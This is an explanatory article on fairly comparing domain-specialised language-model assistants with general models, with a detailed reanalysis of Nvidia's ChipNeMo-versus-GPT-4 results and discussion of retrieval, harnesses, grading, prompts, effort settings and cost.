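# How to compare specialised language-model assistants with general models on technical work

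## What is compared and why it is hard to judge

A language model is a program that learns to produce text and computer code by training on very large amounts of text. A general model is one that its maker sells or releases for all purposes and that customers use without adapting it to their field. A specialised assistant is a language-model system that its makers have adapted to one field through further training, access to the field's documents and tools, or both. Such assistants exist for fields including medicine, law and the natural sciences. Chip design is a useful case to study because much of its knowledge is in manuals and company records that rarely appear in general models' training data, and because machines can check at least part of the work.

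*LLM4EDA* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, sorted the uses of language models in chip design into chatbots that answer engineers' questions, generation of code and scripts, and verification and analysis. Nvidia's ChipNeMo, from 2023, was a prominent early assistant. The software vendors Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now all offer chip-design agents, which are assistants that carry out work in many steps (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). In September 2026 Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a joint system for chip design (Synopsys, 2026). A month later Cadence presented Maestro, a set of models tuned to run its agents. Cadence claims results of up to 30% higher quality than those of a general-purpose model (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*).

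The result of comparing a specialised assistant with a general model depends on which general model was used, what it had to work with, which tasks it received and who decided what counted as quality. Deciding what counts as quality is the hardest part, because a wrong answer can be long, fluent and full of the field's vocabulary, and a hurried grader may well prefer it to a short correct one.

### What makes an assistant specialised

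Domain training takes a general model, called the base model, and trains it further on text, code or examples from one field. To build ChipLingo, a family of models that answer questions about chip-design software, Li, Yu and colleagues (*ChipLingo*, 2026) trained open Qwen3 models on more than 200,000 pages of documentation for over 50 tools, then on about 40,000 questions with answers. When they retrained all of the smaller model's parameters, its score on a general programming test fell from 87.8 to 79.2, which is one reason they chose to retrain only some of the parameters.

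Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. This doesn't require retraining the model, so a company can add a new manual the day a tool changes.

Tools are programs, such as simulators or compilers, that the model can call and whose output it can use in its next step. Downing points out that the chip-design agents now on sale all still depend on older engineering software in this way.

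The harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and files, and lets it make repeated attempts. Two products can contain the same model and differ only in the harness. For example, Cadence's ChipStack agent can run on open Nvidia models or on OpenAI's GPT, according to EMSNow's *Cadence Releases ChipStack AI Super Agent*. A "specialised" product may therefore contain an ordinary general model.

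### Verification, scripting and bug triage

Verification means showing that a design or program meets its specification. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) attributes an estimated 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip to verification. For example, a specification might require a circuit to grant every request within three clock cycles. An engineer or an assistant writes this requirement as an assertion, a short formal statement about the circuit's signals. A simulator can then run the design on many inputs and report violations, and a formal tool can sometimes prove that no input violates the assertion.

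Machines can thus check whether an assertion compiles and holds more easily than whether it matches the specification. If the assistant writes "five cycles" where the specification says three, the assertion still compiles. If the design sometimes takes four cycles, the formal tool may even prove the assertion, although the design violates the specification. Zheng and colleagues warn of this problem, and add that an assistant working from the finished design may copy the design's errors into the assertions.

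Engineers write short programs, called scripts, to control their tools. In chip design, these are usually written in a language called Tcl. An engineer might want a list of every net (an electrical connection) that joins more than 20 points. A script that uses "at least 20" by mistake will run without errors but will also list nets that join exactly 20. A machine can easily check that a script runs, but to check that it does the job, someone has to run it on a suitable design and know what the result should be.

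Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *iScript*, trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to write scripts for Innovus, Cadence's chip-layout tool. They tested it and four general models on 116 tasks. On the first attempt, 69 of iScript's scripts passed a syntax check, against 36 for the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But only 22 of iScript's scripts also did what the task required, against 17 of Gemini's. A grader who checked only syntax would have reported a lead of 33 scripts rather than five.

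Bug triage is deciding what a bug report means, how urgent it is and who should fix it. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the search for duplicates, and cites a figure of around 300 reports a day for the Mozilla project. In *TianoForge* (2026), a triage assistant for firmware (the low-level software that starts a computer), the work also includes spotting invalid reports. One Apache project received a report that programmers had misspelled "Transaction" as "Trasaction" in two code files. The misspelling doesn't cause a malfunction, so a careful triager would classify the report as cleanup and give it low priority.

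Triage is the hardest task to check automatically. A program can compare the assistant's decision with the one in the project's records, but the records are often wrong. Developers pass reports to one another until someone can fix them, which Zhao and colleagues discuss as "bug tossing", so a recorded name may belong to someone who only passed the report on. Reports can also be wrongly labelled as bugs. Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, examined more than 55,000 reports from five collections that researchers use to test bug-finding methods, and found that on average 34.8% of the supposed bugs were not bugs. When they removed the false ones from one collection, the measured performance of all six methods they tried fell by between 5 and 22%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. This suggests that rankings can hold even when some labels are wrong,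 though these methods locate faulty files, so the same may not be true of triage.

### The buyer's question and the researcher's question

A buyer comparing a specialised assistant with a general model wants to know which complete system does the work better, while a researcher may want to know whether specialisation caused the difference. A specialised model can improve greatly on its base model and still do no better than a general one. On a test of questions about chip-design tools, domain training raised the larger ChipLingo model's score to 70.0%, from 36.3% for its base model, but GPT-5.4, a general model with no such training, scored 72.4%. The training clearly worked, but a buyer has no obvious reason to switch to ChipLingo unless they need a model small enough to run on their company's own machines.

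The buyer's experiment runs each system as its vendor supplies it, with its own documents, tools and harness, on the buyer's kind of work, and includes cost in the result. The cause of a difference doesn't matter to the buyer, but the mix of tasks matters a great deal. iScript solved more tasks overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on the ten tasks about netlists (descriptions of a circuit's connections), with up to five attempts at each, Claude solved five and iScript solved two. Ten tasks prove little, so a buyer who mostly works on netlists would want to test more of them before buying.

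A researcher's experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so it needs above all to include the base model. Xu and colleagues compared iScript with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, but not with Qwen3-8B, its base model. The training probably helped, since such a small model would not normally beat these rivals, but the comparison does not show by how much. Specialised models scored lower in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), where four models specialised in science averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The two groups also differed in size, training and settings, so, as the paper cautions, this gap does not show that specialisation does harm.

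When an assistant combines domain training with retrieval, the researcher needs to test at least the base model and the trained model, each with and without documents. Li and colleagues ran these four tests for the smaller ChipLingo model at several stages of its training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of the model | No documents | Relevant documents | Irrelevant documents |
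|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.5 | 31.8 | 23.1 |
| After training on the field's texts | 48.2 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| After further training on questions and answers | 52.1 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| After further training on the use of documents | 59.7 | 64.8 | 57.4 |

The effect of training is the difference between two rows in the same column. For the second row, it is 48.2 − 24.5 = 23.7 points without documents, but only 42.7 − 31.8 = 10.9 points with relevant ones. Training had taught the model the field but made it worse at using the documents it was given. Relevant documents raised the base model's score by 7.3 points and lowered the trained model's by 5.5. The last stage of training fixed this. A researcher who tested the second version only without documents would have reported more than twice the gain of one who tested it only with relevant documents. These figures come from the developers'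 own test, so they are more useful for showing how to design such an experiment than for settling the value of domain training.

Medical studies disagree about whether retrieval can replace domain training. In *MedMeta* (2026), models had to write the conclusions of medical reviews. The specialised MedGemma did better than its general counterpart Gemma when both worked from memory, but neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference once both had source material. By contrast, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that domain training significantly helped small models answer exam questions, while passages from a textbook-style collection did not. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this disagreement, because a model needs the studies to summarise them, while an exam question may depend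 on reasoning that no single passage supplies. Neither result necessarily applies to chip design.

The harness can also affect the result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. On this evidence, a specialised assistant's whole lead could come from its harness. Later work suggests this is less common. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. Swapping the harness altered about as many outcomes as running the same system again, although with particular models one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points or led by 14. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test with three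 models and 642 programming tasks, the choice of harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in success and the choice of model for 2.7%. The later studies are more convincing because they separate the harness's effect from chance or from task difficulty. But they compared harnesses built for general programming. A chip-design harness may include a simulator or a company's manuals, which the general model lacks, so the difference there could be much larger.

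### Four ways of grading

An evaluator can run the answer, compare it with a reference answer, or have experts or another language model judge it. No method is both the cheapest and the most reliable.

Running the answer means executing the script, simulating the design or putting the assertion through a formal tool. It gives the most trustworthy evidence about whatever the test covers, and once the test is ready, checking each further answer takes little effort. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies, stresses the human effort needed to write good tests and set up the environment to run them. For Innovus scripts, a full check also requires the commercial tool itself, which is why Xu and colleagues ran theirs only in a small test environment and used a model to judge whether they functioned correctly.

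Experts prepare a reference answer in advance, and a person or a program then checks other answers against it. This works well for a question with one short answer but less well for scripts, since two correct scripts may have few commands in common.

Expert judgement can assess things that no test covers, such as whether a triage decision was sensible given the report. He and colleagues regard expert judgement as the ideal, but they cite a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it requires time, specialised knowledge and money. Experts also get tired, and they can show length bias, the tendency to prefer a longer answer more than its content deserves.

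A model judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other systems. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its verdicts can be trusted only as far as they agree with experts' verdicts on the same kind of work. For iScript, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the systems being compared. It was given the reference script and extracts from the manuals. Engineers then reviewed 100 scripts that had passed the syntax check. The judge had accepted 39 of them, and the engineers accepted the same 39 plus three more that did the job with different commands from the reference script. This is good agreement, but a single total does not show whether the judge was equally strict with every system.

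Evaluators often use a cheap method on everything and an expensive one on a sample. Asad and colleagues had a language model classify 55,000 bug reports at about $0.0003 each. Two of the researchers then labelled 382 reports by hand to check the model's accuracy. Their labels agreed with the model's for 96% of the reports it had classified as bugs and 85% of those it had classified as not bugs.

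## A worked case of a chip-design assistant against GPT-4

ChipNeMo is a family of models that Nvidia built for its own chip designers. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) tested the first version against LLaMA2, the open general model from Meta that they had built it on. In a 2024 revision of the paper, they added a larger ChipNeMo and a stronger general model for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4. They concluded that ChipNeMo did better than GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts, and was competitive at summarising and analysing bugs.

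Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the comparison is out of date. On the circuit-writing tasks in *ChipBench* (2026), GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, solved 10% at the first attempt and GPT-5.2 solved 26%. But Liu and colleagues published scores detailed enough for a reader to work out how much each win depended on the test conditions.

### How Nvidia set up the test

The larger ChipNeMo began as LLaMA2-70B, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Nvidia trained it further on about 24 billion tokens (words or parts of words), over 90% of them from its own design files, documentation and bug reports. Nvidia then gave it chat training, which teaches a model to respond to requests. It made four versions, using two chat-training methods, each with and without 1,430 examples from Nvidia's experts.

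For the chatbot test, designers wrote 88 questions about Nvidia's specifications, test environments and build system. People rated the answers from 1 to 7.

The scripts were for two tools, an in-house Python library for editing and analysing designs and a commercial timing-analysis tool that engineers control in Tcl. Easy and medium tasks needed one to four lines of code, and a program checked the answers. Each system had five attempts at each of these tasks and passed if at least one succeeded (pass@5). Each tool also had 25 hard tasks taken from real work. Each system had one attempt at each hard task, which engineers rated from 0 to 10 for partial correctness.

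The last test used 30 bugs with long histories. For each bug, each system wrote a technical summary and a managerial summary, then recommended someone to take on the work. People rated all three outputs from 1 to 7.

The table gives the main results. LLaMA2-70B-Chat is Meta's chat version of the base model. The ChipNeMo column shows the version trained with the experts' examples, except in the first two rows, where a version trained without them did best and is shown instead.

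| Task | Scoring | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B-Chat | ChipNeMo-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 1–7 | 2.84 | 1.81 | 5.12 |
| Questions, with retrieval | 1–7 | 4.52 | 3.86 | 5.68 |
| Python scripts, easy (146) | % passed | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Python scripts, medium (28) | % passed | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Python scripts, hard (25) | 0–10 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Tcl scripts, easy (708) | % passed | 20 | 7 | 45 |
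| Tcl scripts, medium (27) | % passed | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| Tcl scripts, hard (25) | 0–10 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Technical summary of a bug | 1–7 | 6.30 | 4.35 | 5.05 |
| Managerial summary of a bug | 1–7 | 6.25 | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Recommended person for a bug | 1–7 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.27 |

### The chatbot's lead halved when both systems had the documents

Without retrieval, ChipNeMo led GPT-4 by 5.12 − 2.84 = 2.28 points. With retrieval, the lead was 5.68 − 4.52 = 1.16 points, about half as much. Retrieval raised GPT-4's score by 1.68 points and ChipNeMo's by only 0.56. This difference is expected because the designers had based their questions on about 1,800 internal documents. ChipNeMo's training data included Nvidia's documentation, so it probably contained many of the answers already, while GPT-4 could get them only through retrieval.

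The remaining lead of 1.16 is better evidence that the training helped. ChipNeMo scored higher without documents than GPT-4 did with them, which matters to a company whose retrieval often fails.

Retrieval fetched eight passages for each question, and the researchers counted a hit when these included the passage that the designers had marked as relevant. The chatbot's headline score of 6.0 covers only the hits, on which ChipNeMo scored 6.02. It scored 4.78 on the misses and 5.68 overall. The overall score is more useful because an engineer using the chatbot doesn't know in advance whether retrieval will find the relevant passage.

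That score also comes from the best of four versions. The version used in the rest of the table scored 5.26 with retrieval, which cuts the lead over GPT-4 to 0.74. The version that won the chatbot test scored only 1.4 on the hard Python scripts, against 3.6 for the other version. Nvidia could run a different version for each job, but no single model achieved both results. Picking the best version after seeing the scores also favours Nvidia's assistant, because it had four entries in this test and GPT-4 had one.

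ChipNeMo's lead over GPT-4 was 1.25 points on hits and 0.74 on misses. If the advantage came from remembering facts, it should have been smaller on hits, where GPT-4 had the right passage. ChipNeMo may have made better use of the passage because it understood the company's vocabulary better. The raters may also have liked answers that sounded like a colleague's. The scores aren't enough to separate these explanations. The 2023 version, which used a 10-point scale, had the more expected pattern. LLaMA2-70B-Chat beat a small ChipNeMo on hits, 8.38 to 7.86, and lost on misses, 5.20 to 6.36. Overall they tied at 7.40.

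It is also unclear whether the two systems received the same passages. The overall score should be the average of the hit and miss scores, weighted by the number of questions in each group. GPT-4 scored 4.77 on hits, 4.04 on misses and 4.52 overall, so its share of hits must have been (4.52 − 4.04) / (4.77 − 4.04), or about 66%. The same calculation gives 73% for ChipNeMo. The shares should match if every system had the same passages and the raters scored every answer, and in the 2023 version they do, at 69%. Equal shares would change the lead by less than 0.1 points, but an evaluator can rule out the problem by saving the retrieved passages and giving every system the same ones.

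### Scripts for a tool that GPT-4 had never seen

GPT-4 solved none of the 174 easy and medium Python tasks, even with five attempts at each. The tasks used a library internal to Nvidia, so GPT-4 had no access to its function names. A good programmer without the library's documentation would probably also have failed them all.

Liu and colleagues also ran ChipNeMo with retrieval, which supplied descriptions of the relevant functions. Their results table has no such run for GPT-4. GPT-4's zero therefore shows that a model needs some source of knowledge about the library, but not how well GPT-4 would have written scripts given those descriptions.

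The 2023 version gives some idea of what might have happened. For ten hard Python tasks, the researchers chose the relevant descriptions by hand and gave them to every model. LLaMA2-70B-Chat had passed only 3% of the easy tasks and 4% of the medium ones without descriptions. With them, it scored 49% on the hard tasks, ahead of the small ChipNeMo's 41%. On ten hard Tcl tasks, also with descriptions, it scored 18% to the small ChipNeMo's 36%. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLaMA2 is good at Python in general but had seen little Tcl. Ten tasks per tool are too few to confirm this explanation, but it is plausible, and it would mean that a manual can replace domain training more easily for a common programming language than for a rare one.

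GPT-4 did better on the commercial Tcl tool than on Nvidia's private library. On the medium tasks it solved 14 of 27 and ChipNeMo solved 15. On a public test of writing circuits in Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware, GPT-4 scored 43.5% and ChipNeMo 27.6%. ChipNeMo's base model scored 30.8%, so domain training did not help on this test. However, *Assessing Economic Viability* (2024), a later comparison of code for chip design, reports that ChipNeMo did better than GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

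GPT-4 passed 20% of the easy Tcl tasks but 52% of the medium ones, and ChipNeMo also did better on the medium tasks. The labels may not reflect the real difficulty, or the check may have rejected scripts that did the job differently from the reference answer. Such rejections would lower GPT-4's score more, because ChipNeMo's chat training included scripts that Nvidia's engineers had written for the same tool.

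Retrieval had opposite effects on ChipNeMo's easy and hard scripts:

| Scripts | ChipNeMo without retrieval | ChipNeMo with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python, easy | 49% | 77% |
| Python, hard | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Tcl, easy | 45% | 84% |
| Tcl, hard | 2.9 | 0.8 |

An easy script may need only one or two correct function names, so a description of the function supplies most of the answer. A hard script has to combine several functions correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining existing retrieval methods with code generation. With retrieval, ChipNeMo's score on hard Tcl scripts fell below the 1.1 that GPT-4 scored without retrieval. Whether an evaluator recommended retrieval would therefore have depended on whether they tested only easy tasks or only hard ones.

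ChipNeMo's best score on hard scripts was 3.6 out of 10, far better than GPT-4's 0.0, but an engineer would still have to repair or rewrite much of its code. A buyer should look at each system's score as well as the gap between them, since the better one may still be too poor to use.

### GPT-4 won every bug task

In the bug test, each system was given the full report and its comments, so GPT-4 had the same information as ChipNeMo. GPT-4 beat ChipNeMo on all three tasks, by 1.25, 1.00 and 1.73 points. Liu and colleagues call ChipNeMo's performance here competitive, but they say it surpassed GPT-4 in the chatbot test with retrieval, where its lead of 1.16 points was about the same size. If they had decided beforehand how large a lead counts as a win, they would have had to describe both results in the same way.

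The 2023 version has a similar mismatch between its introduction and its tables. The introduction says that ChipNeMo models "dramatically" outperform every unadapted model, including in human evaluations. But in the tables, LLaMA2-70B-Chat matches the small ChipNeMo on questions and beats it on hard Python scripts and all three bug tasks.

Many reports were too long for ChipNeMo to read at once, so a program split them into pieces and had the model summarise each piece, then summarise the summaries. The researchers took care to test GPT-4 the same way. They also tested it with each report given whole, and it scored 6.14, 6.45 and 5.78, little different from before. The splitting therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's win, and it had little effect on GPT-4's scores.

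Recommending a person for the work is the closest of the three tasks to bug triage. Here ChipNeMo scored 4.27 and LLaMA2-70B-Chat scored 5.00, although two other versions of ChipNeMo reached 5.45. The researchers relied on ratings, but they could have checked each name against the company's records of who did the work, though such records are imperfect.

Liu and colleagues did not test triage, which they defined as helping engineers debug a design or tool from its logs and reports. Nvidia's design teams had listed it as a possible use, but the researchers left it for later work. A good bug summary is useful to a manager, but it doesn't show that the model can find the cause or judge the urgency.

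### Multiple-choice tests pointed the other way

Nvidia's experts also helped write multiple-choice tests for each use, which are much cheaper to run than human ratings. On 94 questions about Nvidia's designs, ChipNeMo beat GPT-4 by 76.6% to 58.4%, in line with the chatbot result. The other two tests ranked the models in the opposite order from the real tasks. GPT-4 scored higher on the scripting test, 77.4% to 73.9%, although ChipNeMo wrote better scripts. On the bug test, ChipNeMo led by 65.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4's bug summaries were better.

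These reversed leads are small, amounting to fewer than three of the 74 scripting questions and fewer than two of the 70 bug questions. The multiple-choice tests are better read as showing no clear difference, but they still missed the large differences that appeared on the real tasks. A team that relied on the scripting test would have expected GPT-4 to do about as well as ChipNeMo with the Python library, but GPT-4 solved none of the tasks that used it.

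For scripting, the likely reason is that a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, so a model with good general programming knowledge can often rule out the wrong ones. To write a script, the model has to produce the function's name itself and use it correctly. For bugs, the real task was mostly to summarise a text the model was given, which requires little specialist knowledge.

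The multiple-choice test also used an earlier version of ChipNeMo, which had finished its domain training but not its chat training, while GPT-4 was a finished product. Chat training made a large difference to the real tasks. Including the experts' examples in it raised ChipNeMo's pass rate on easy Python scripts from 19% to 49%. So even a perfect multiple-choice test of the earlier model could not have predicted how well the finished assistant would write scripts.

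### What the paper leaves out about its raters

All the chatbot, bug and hard-script results depend on human ratings. The paper does not say how many people gave them, whether the raters knew which system had written each answer, or how closely they agreed. According to its list of contributions, the same four people designed the chatbot, provided its training examples and tests, and conducted the evaluation. Their knowledge of the subject was an advantage, but they also had a reason to want ChipNeMo to win, which may have raised its scores if they could see which answers it had written.

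The number of ratings is also uncertain. GPT-4's average of 6.25 for managerial summaries cannot come from one whole-number rating for each of 30 bugs, because the ratings would have to add up to 187.5. For the systems that read the reports in pieces, every average for the two kinds of summary fits 20 ratings, and every average for the recommended person fits 11. If those are the true numbers, the evidence on assignment is much weaker than a test of 30 bugs would suggest.

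Ratings can also change between rounds. LLaMA2-70B-Chat scored 3.91 for the people it recommended in the 2023 version and 5.00 in the 2024 version, on the same seven-point scale. The sets of bugs were different, and perhaps the raters were too. The 1.09-point difference is almost as large as ChipNeMo's lead over GPT-4 in the chatbot test with retrieval. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same people rate all the systems on the same tasks in the same round.

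A later Nvidia paper, *ChipAlign* (Deng, Bai and Ren, 2024), gives some support to the chatbot result. ChipNeMo and LLaMA2-70B-Chat answered 39 questions from hardware engineers, both with retrieved documents, and GPT-4 scored each answer against a reference answer. ChipNeMo won by 66.75 to 57.00 out of 100. Human raters in the earlier test also scored ChipNeMo higher, but its lead there was 30% of the scale (1.82 points on a scale from 1 to 7), compared with about 10% here. The questions were different too, so the change of grader may not explain the smaller lead.

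Deng and colleagues also found that ChipNeMo was weak at following instructions, which the earlier ratings had not measured separately. On 541 prompts with explicit instructions, such as to list exactly ten names, ChipNeMo followed all the instructions 27.9% of the time, against 43.2% for LLaMA2-70B-Chat. In one example from the engineers' questions, both models were told to rely on the documents but gave a command that the documents did not support. The judge still gave the two answers 25 and 50 points out of 100.

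One of ChipNeMo's published answers shows how hard a rater's job can be, because it reads like the work of an expert but is partly wrong. The question was why designers add retiming stages, which are storage elements placed along a long path so that a signal can cross it over several clock cycles. The answer correctly mentions timing and the distance between parts of the chip, but then says that the stages reduce the time a signal takes to travel between those parts. The stages shorten each step, which lets the clock run faster, but the whole journey usually takes no less time. The answer also says the stages can reduce noise and interference, which is not a usual reason for using them.

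## Giving both systems fair conditions

ChipNeMo's lead over GPT-4 as a chatbot halved once both systems could look up Nvidia's documents, although neither model had changed. An evaluator should therefore settle the conditions of a comparison in writing before the first run. Anyone who adjusts them after seeing scores can unintentionally favour one side.

For a buyer, conditions are fair if each system runs the way a competent team would use it, within the same budget, even if the two setups differ. Testing a general model without manuals makes sense only if the buyer would never give it any.

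### What to fix before the first run

The evaluator should record the exact version of each model and the date of each run. Vendors change the model behind a product name, and some products pass certain requests to a different model, so it helps to log which one answered. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares its assistants with DeepSeek V3 in one set of experiments and V3.2 in another, because DeepSeek had changed its service in the meantime.

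Both systems should also have the same documents and tools. If only the specialised assistant can run its script and read the error message, it can correct mistakes that would remain in the general model's script. Sometimes the evaluator can't remove such a difference, for example when a vendor sells its assistant only as part of its own software. In that case, the test compares whole products and can't show which model is better.

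Instructions are harder to equalise, because a prompt that helps one model can severely hurt another. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) had 18 models write circuits in Verilog. Two VeriThoughts models and two VeriReason models had domain training in Verilog. Each model received the task suite's own plain prompt and then several variants. Some variants demanded a fixed answer format, and others told the model to rewrite the specification before writing the circuit, in each case with or without an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how pass@10 changed from the plain prompt, in percentage points, on one of the two task suites.

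| Model | Fixed format | Fixed format, with reasoning | Rewriting | Rewriting, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriThoughts-7B | −16.6 | −27.8 | −25.3 | −39.4 |
| VeriThoughts-14B | −28.5 | −34.7 | −29.4 | −32.8 |
| VeriReason-7B | +2.2 | +6.2 | −38.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | −34.0 | +3.8 | −3.0 | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.9 | +2.7 | +0.2 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.1 | 0.0 | −5.1 | −5.6 |

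Across both suites, the VeriThoughts models lost between 17 and 39 points. Collini and colleagues think this is because their training examples all used one rigid format, which made the models worse at following other instructions. The scores of the seven commercial general models changed by at most 8.4 points. But domain training isn't the only cause of such losses. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a general programming model, lost 34 points from the fixed format alone and recovered when it reasoned first. GPT-5 mini lost points because it tended to add a test program that nobody had asked for, which made the automatic check fail for a reason that had little to do with its circuits.

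A single shared prompt favours whichever system it suits better. It is fairer to give each side the same amount of time to tune its instructions on practice tasks, with the instructions then left unchanged during the test. General models can benefit from tuning too. OpenAI found that better prompting improved results on GDPval, its test of professional work.

Good prompting can also replace some domain training. Collini and colleagues compared the specialised models, using the plain prompt, with their base models, each using the prompt that gave it the highest test score. The VeriReason models kept little advantage on one suite, but the smaller VeriReason and VeriThoughts models still led clearly on the other. Choosing prompts by test score slightly favours the base models, so the leads on the second suite are fairly good evidence that the training helped there.

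### Effort, attempts, time and cost

Many models now let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and this setting can greatly affect the result of a comparison. Noeri, a start-up that builds specialised systems from open models, published results at several settings in *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). On a suite of drug-discovery tasks, Noeri's system scored 75.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 55.8% at low effort and 74.8% at very high effort, which reduced Noeri's lead from about 20 points to about one. More effort doesn't always help, so the evaluator should try several settings on practice tasks.

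Both systems should also have the same number of attempts, or the same budget for them, because extra attempts can improve results. One of Wang and colleagues' assistants wrote scripts that passed a syntax check on 13 of 20 tasks with one attempt and on 16 of 20 with three. Extra attempts help an engineer only if there is a way to tell which script is right, such as running a simulator.

On long tasks, the time limit can change the ranking. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), five models worked on 134 tasks for up to 12 hours. The researchers found that each model's average score S after t hours closely followed the formula

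S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the score the model approaches with unlimited time, t_mid is the number of hours it needs to reach half of that score, and β controls the shape of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.8, these values were 0.55, 0.8 and 0.93. For GPT-5.5, they were 0.60, 0.9 and 0.53. After one hour the formula gives Claude 0.30 and GPT-5.5 0.31, which is practically a tie. After 12 hours it gives Claude 0.51 and GPT-5.5 0.48.

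Systems given the same amount of time can still cost different amounts to run. In one task from Vals AI's *RSI Index*, models had 24 hours and one graphics processor to develop a program that compresses text. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.46 at a cost of $455, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.45 for $113. Vals AI lists the harness, effort setting and cost beside each score, so readers can judge whether the extra 0.01 was worth the money.

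When systems differ widely in cost, the evaluator can compare them at equal cost and at each system's best setting. On a suite of finance and law tasks, Noeri's system scored 66.0% at $0.13 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.1% at the same cost and 55.4% at its best setting, which cost $0.52 per task. Noeri's system led by 13.9 points at equal cost and by 10.6 points when both systems were at their best.

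The buyer should also count the one-off cost of specialising a system. Noeri's system saves about $0.39 per task compared with Claude's best setting, so if specialising it cost $40,000, the buyer would need to run about 100,000 tasks to recover the money.

### Four cells and a third system

A basic comparison tests the specialised assistant and the general model, each with and without the field's documents. Testing without documents shows how much each model can do from its training alone. Adding them shows how well it uses reference material, and is closer to how most companies would run it.

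These four cells don't isolate the effect of domain training, because the general model usually also differs from the assistant in size and age. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* acknowledges this limit in its own results. The evaluator therefore has to add the assistant's base model as a third system, again with and without documents.

The main test of TCADGPT covers almost all of these cells. Wang and colleagues built this chip-engineering assistant to answer questions about TCAD, software that simulates how transistors are made and how they behave. They trained Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B on about 1.5 million questions and answers that another model had written from manuals, textbooks and training documents. They then tested it on 264 questions written by experts. In the runs with documents, retrieval drew on the same kinds of sources as the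 training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| TCADGPT | 85.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | 24.6 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | not reported |

Domain training raised the score by 61.0 points without documents (from 24.6 to 85.6) but by only 6.0 points with them (from 58.0 to 64.0). Documents raised the base model's score by 33.4 points and lowered TCADGPT's by 21.6. In one example, TCADGPT was asked which equations describe two kinds of simulation. It gave the equations from memory, but when given the manual, it replied only that they were equations 36 and 38. The training questions were in Chinese and much of the manual text was in English, which may have made the problem worse.

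When both systems always search the manuals, TCADGPT does slightly worse than DeepSeek V3. But a buyer can turn retrieval off for a system it harms, and so should compare the best version of each. TCADGPT then leads by 85.6% to 67.0%. This 18.6-point margin is still large, but it is about half of TCADGPT's 35.6-point lead when neither system had documents.

The evaluator also has to run the base model properly. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited a tiny fraction of the parameters of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the researchers had run Qwen in a reasoning mode in which it often repeated itself until it ran out of space. With that mode off, as it is by default, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%.

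### An outdated rival makes the assistant look better

Wang and colleagues emphasise TCADGPT's lead over GPT-4o, 85.6% to 46.6%. Their paper appeared in January 2026, when GPT-4o was already old and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. GPT-4o also had no documents to consult. Documents raised DeepSeek V3's score by 17 points, and the same gain for GPT-4o would have cut the lead from 39 points to 22. A newer model might have reduced it further.

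The scores by topic support this suspicion. On general questions about device physics, TCADGPT scored 93.9% and GPT-4o 90.9%. On questions about the tool that displays results, TCADGPT scored 67.5% and GPT-4o 15.0%. GPT-4o did well on the physics but poorly on the commands, which an engineer would normally look up in the manual.

In April 2026, Li and colleagues compared ChipLingo with newer general models. The larger ChipLingo model lost narrowly to GPT-5.4 and finished 1.1 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 13.7 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2. If DeepSeek had been the only general model tested, the result would have been a clear win for domain training.

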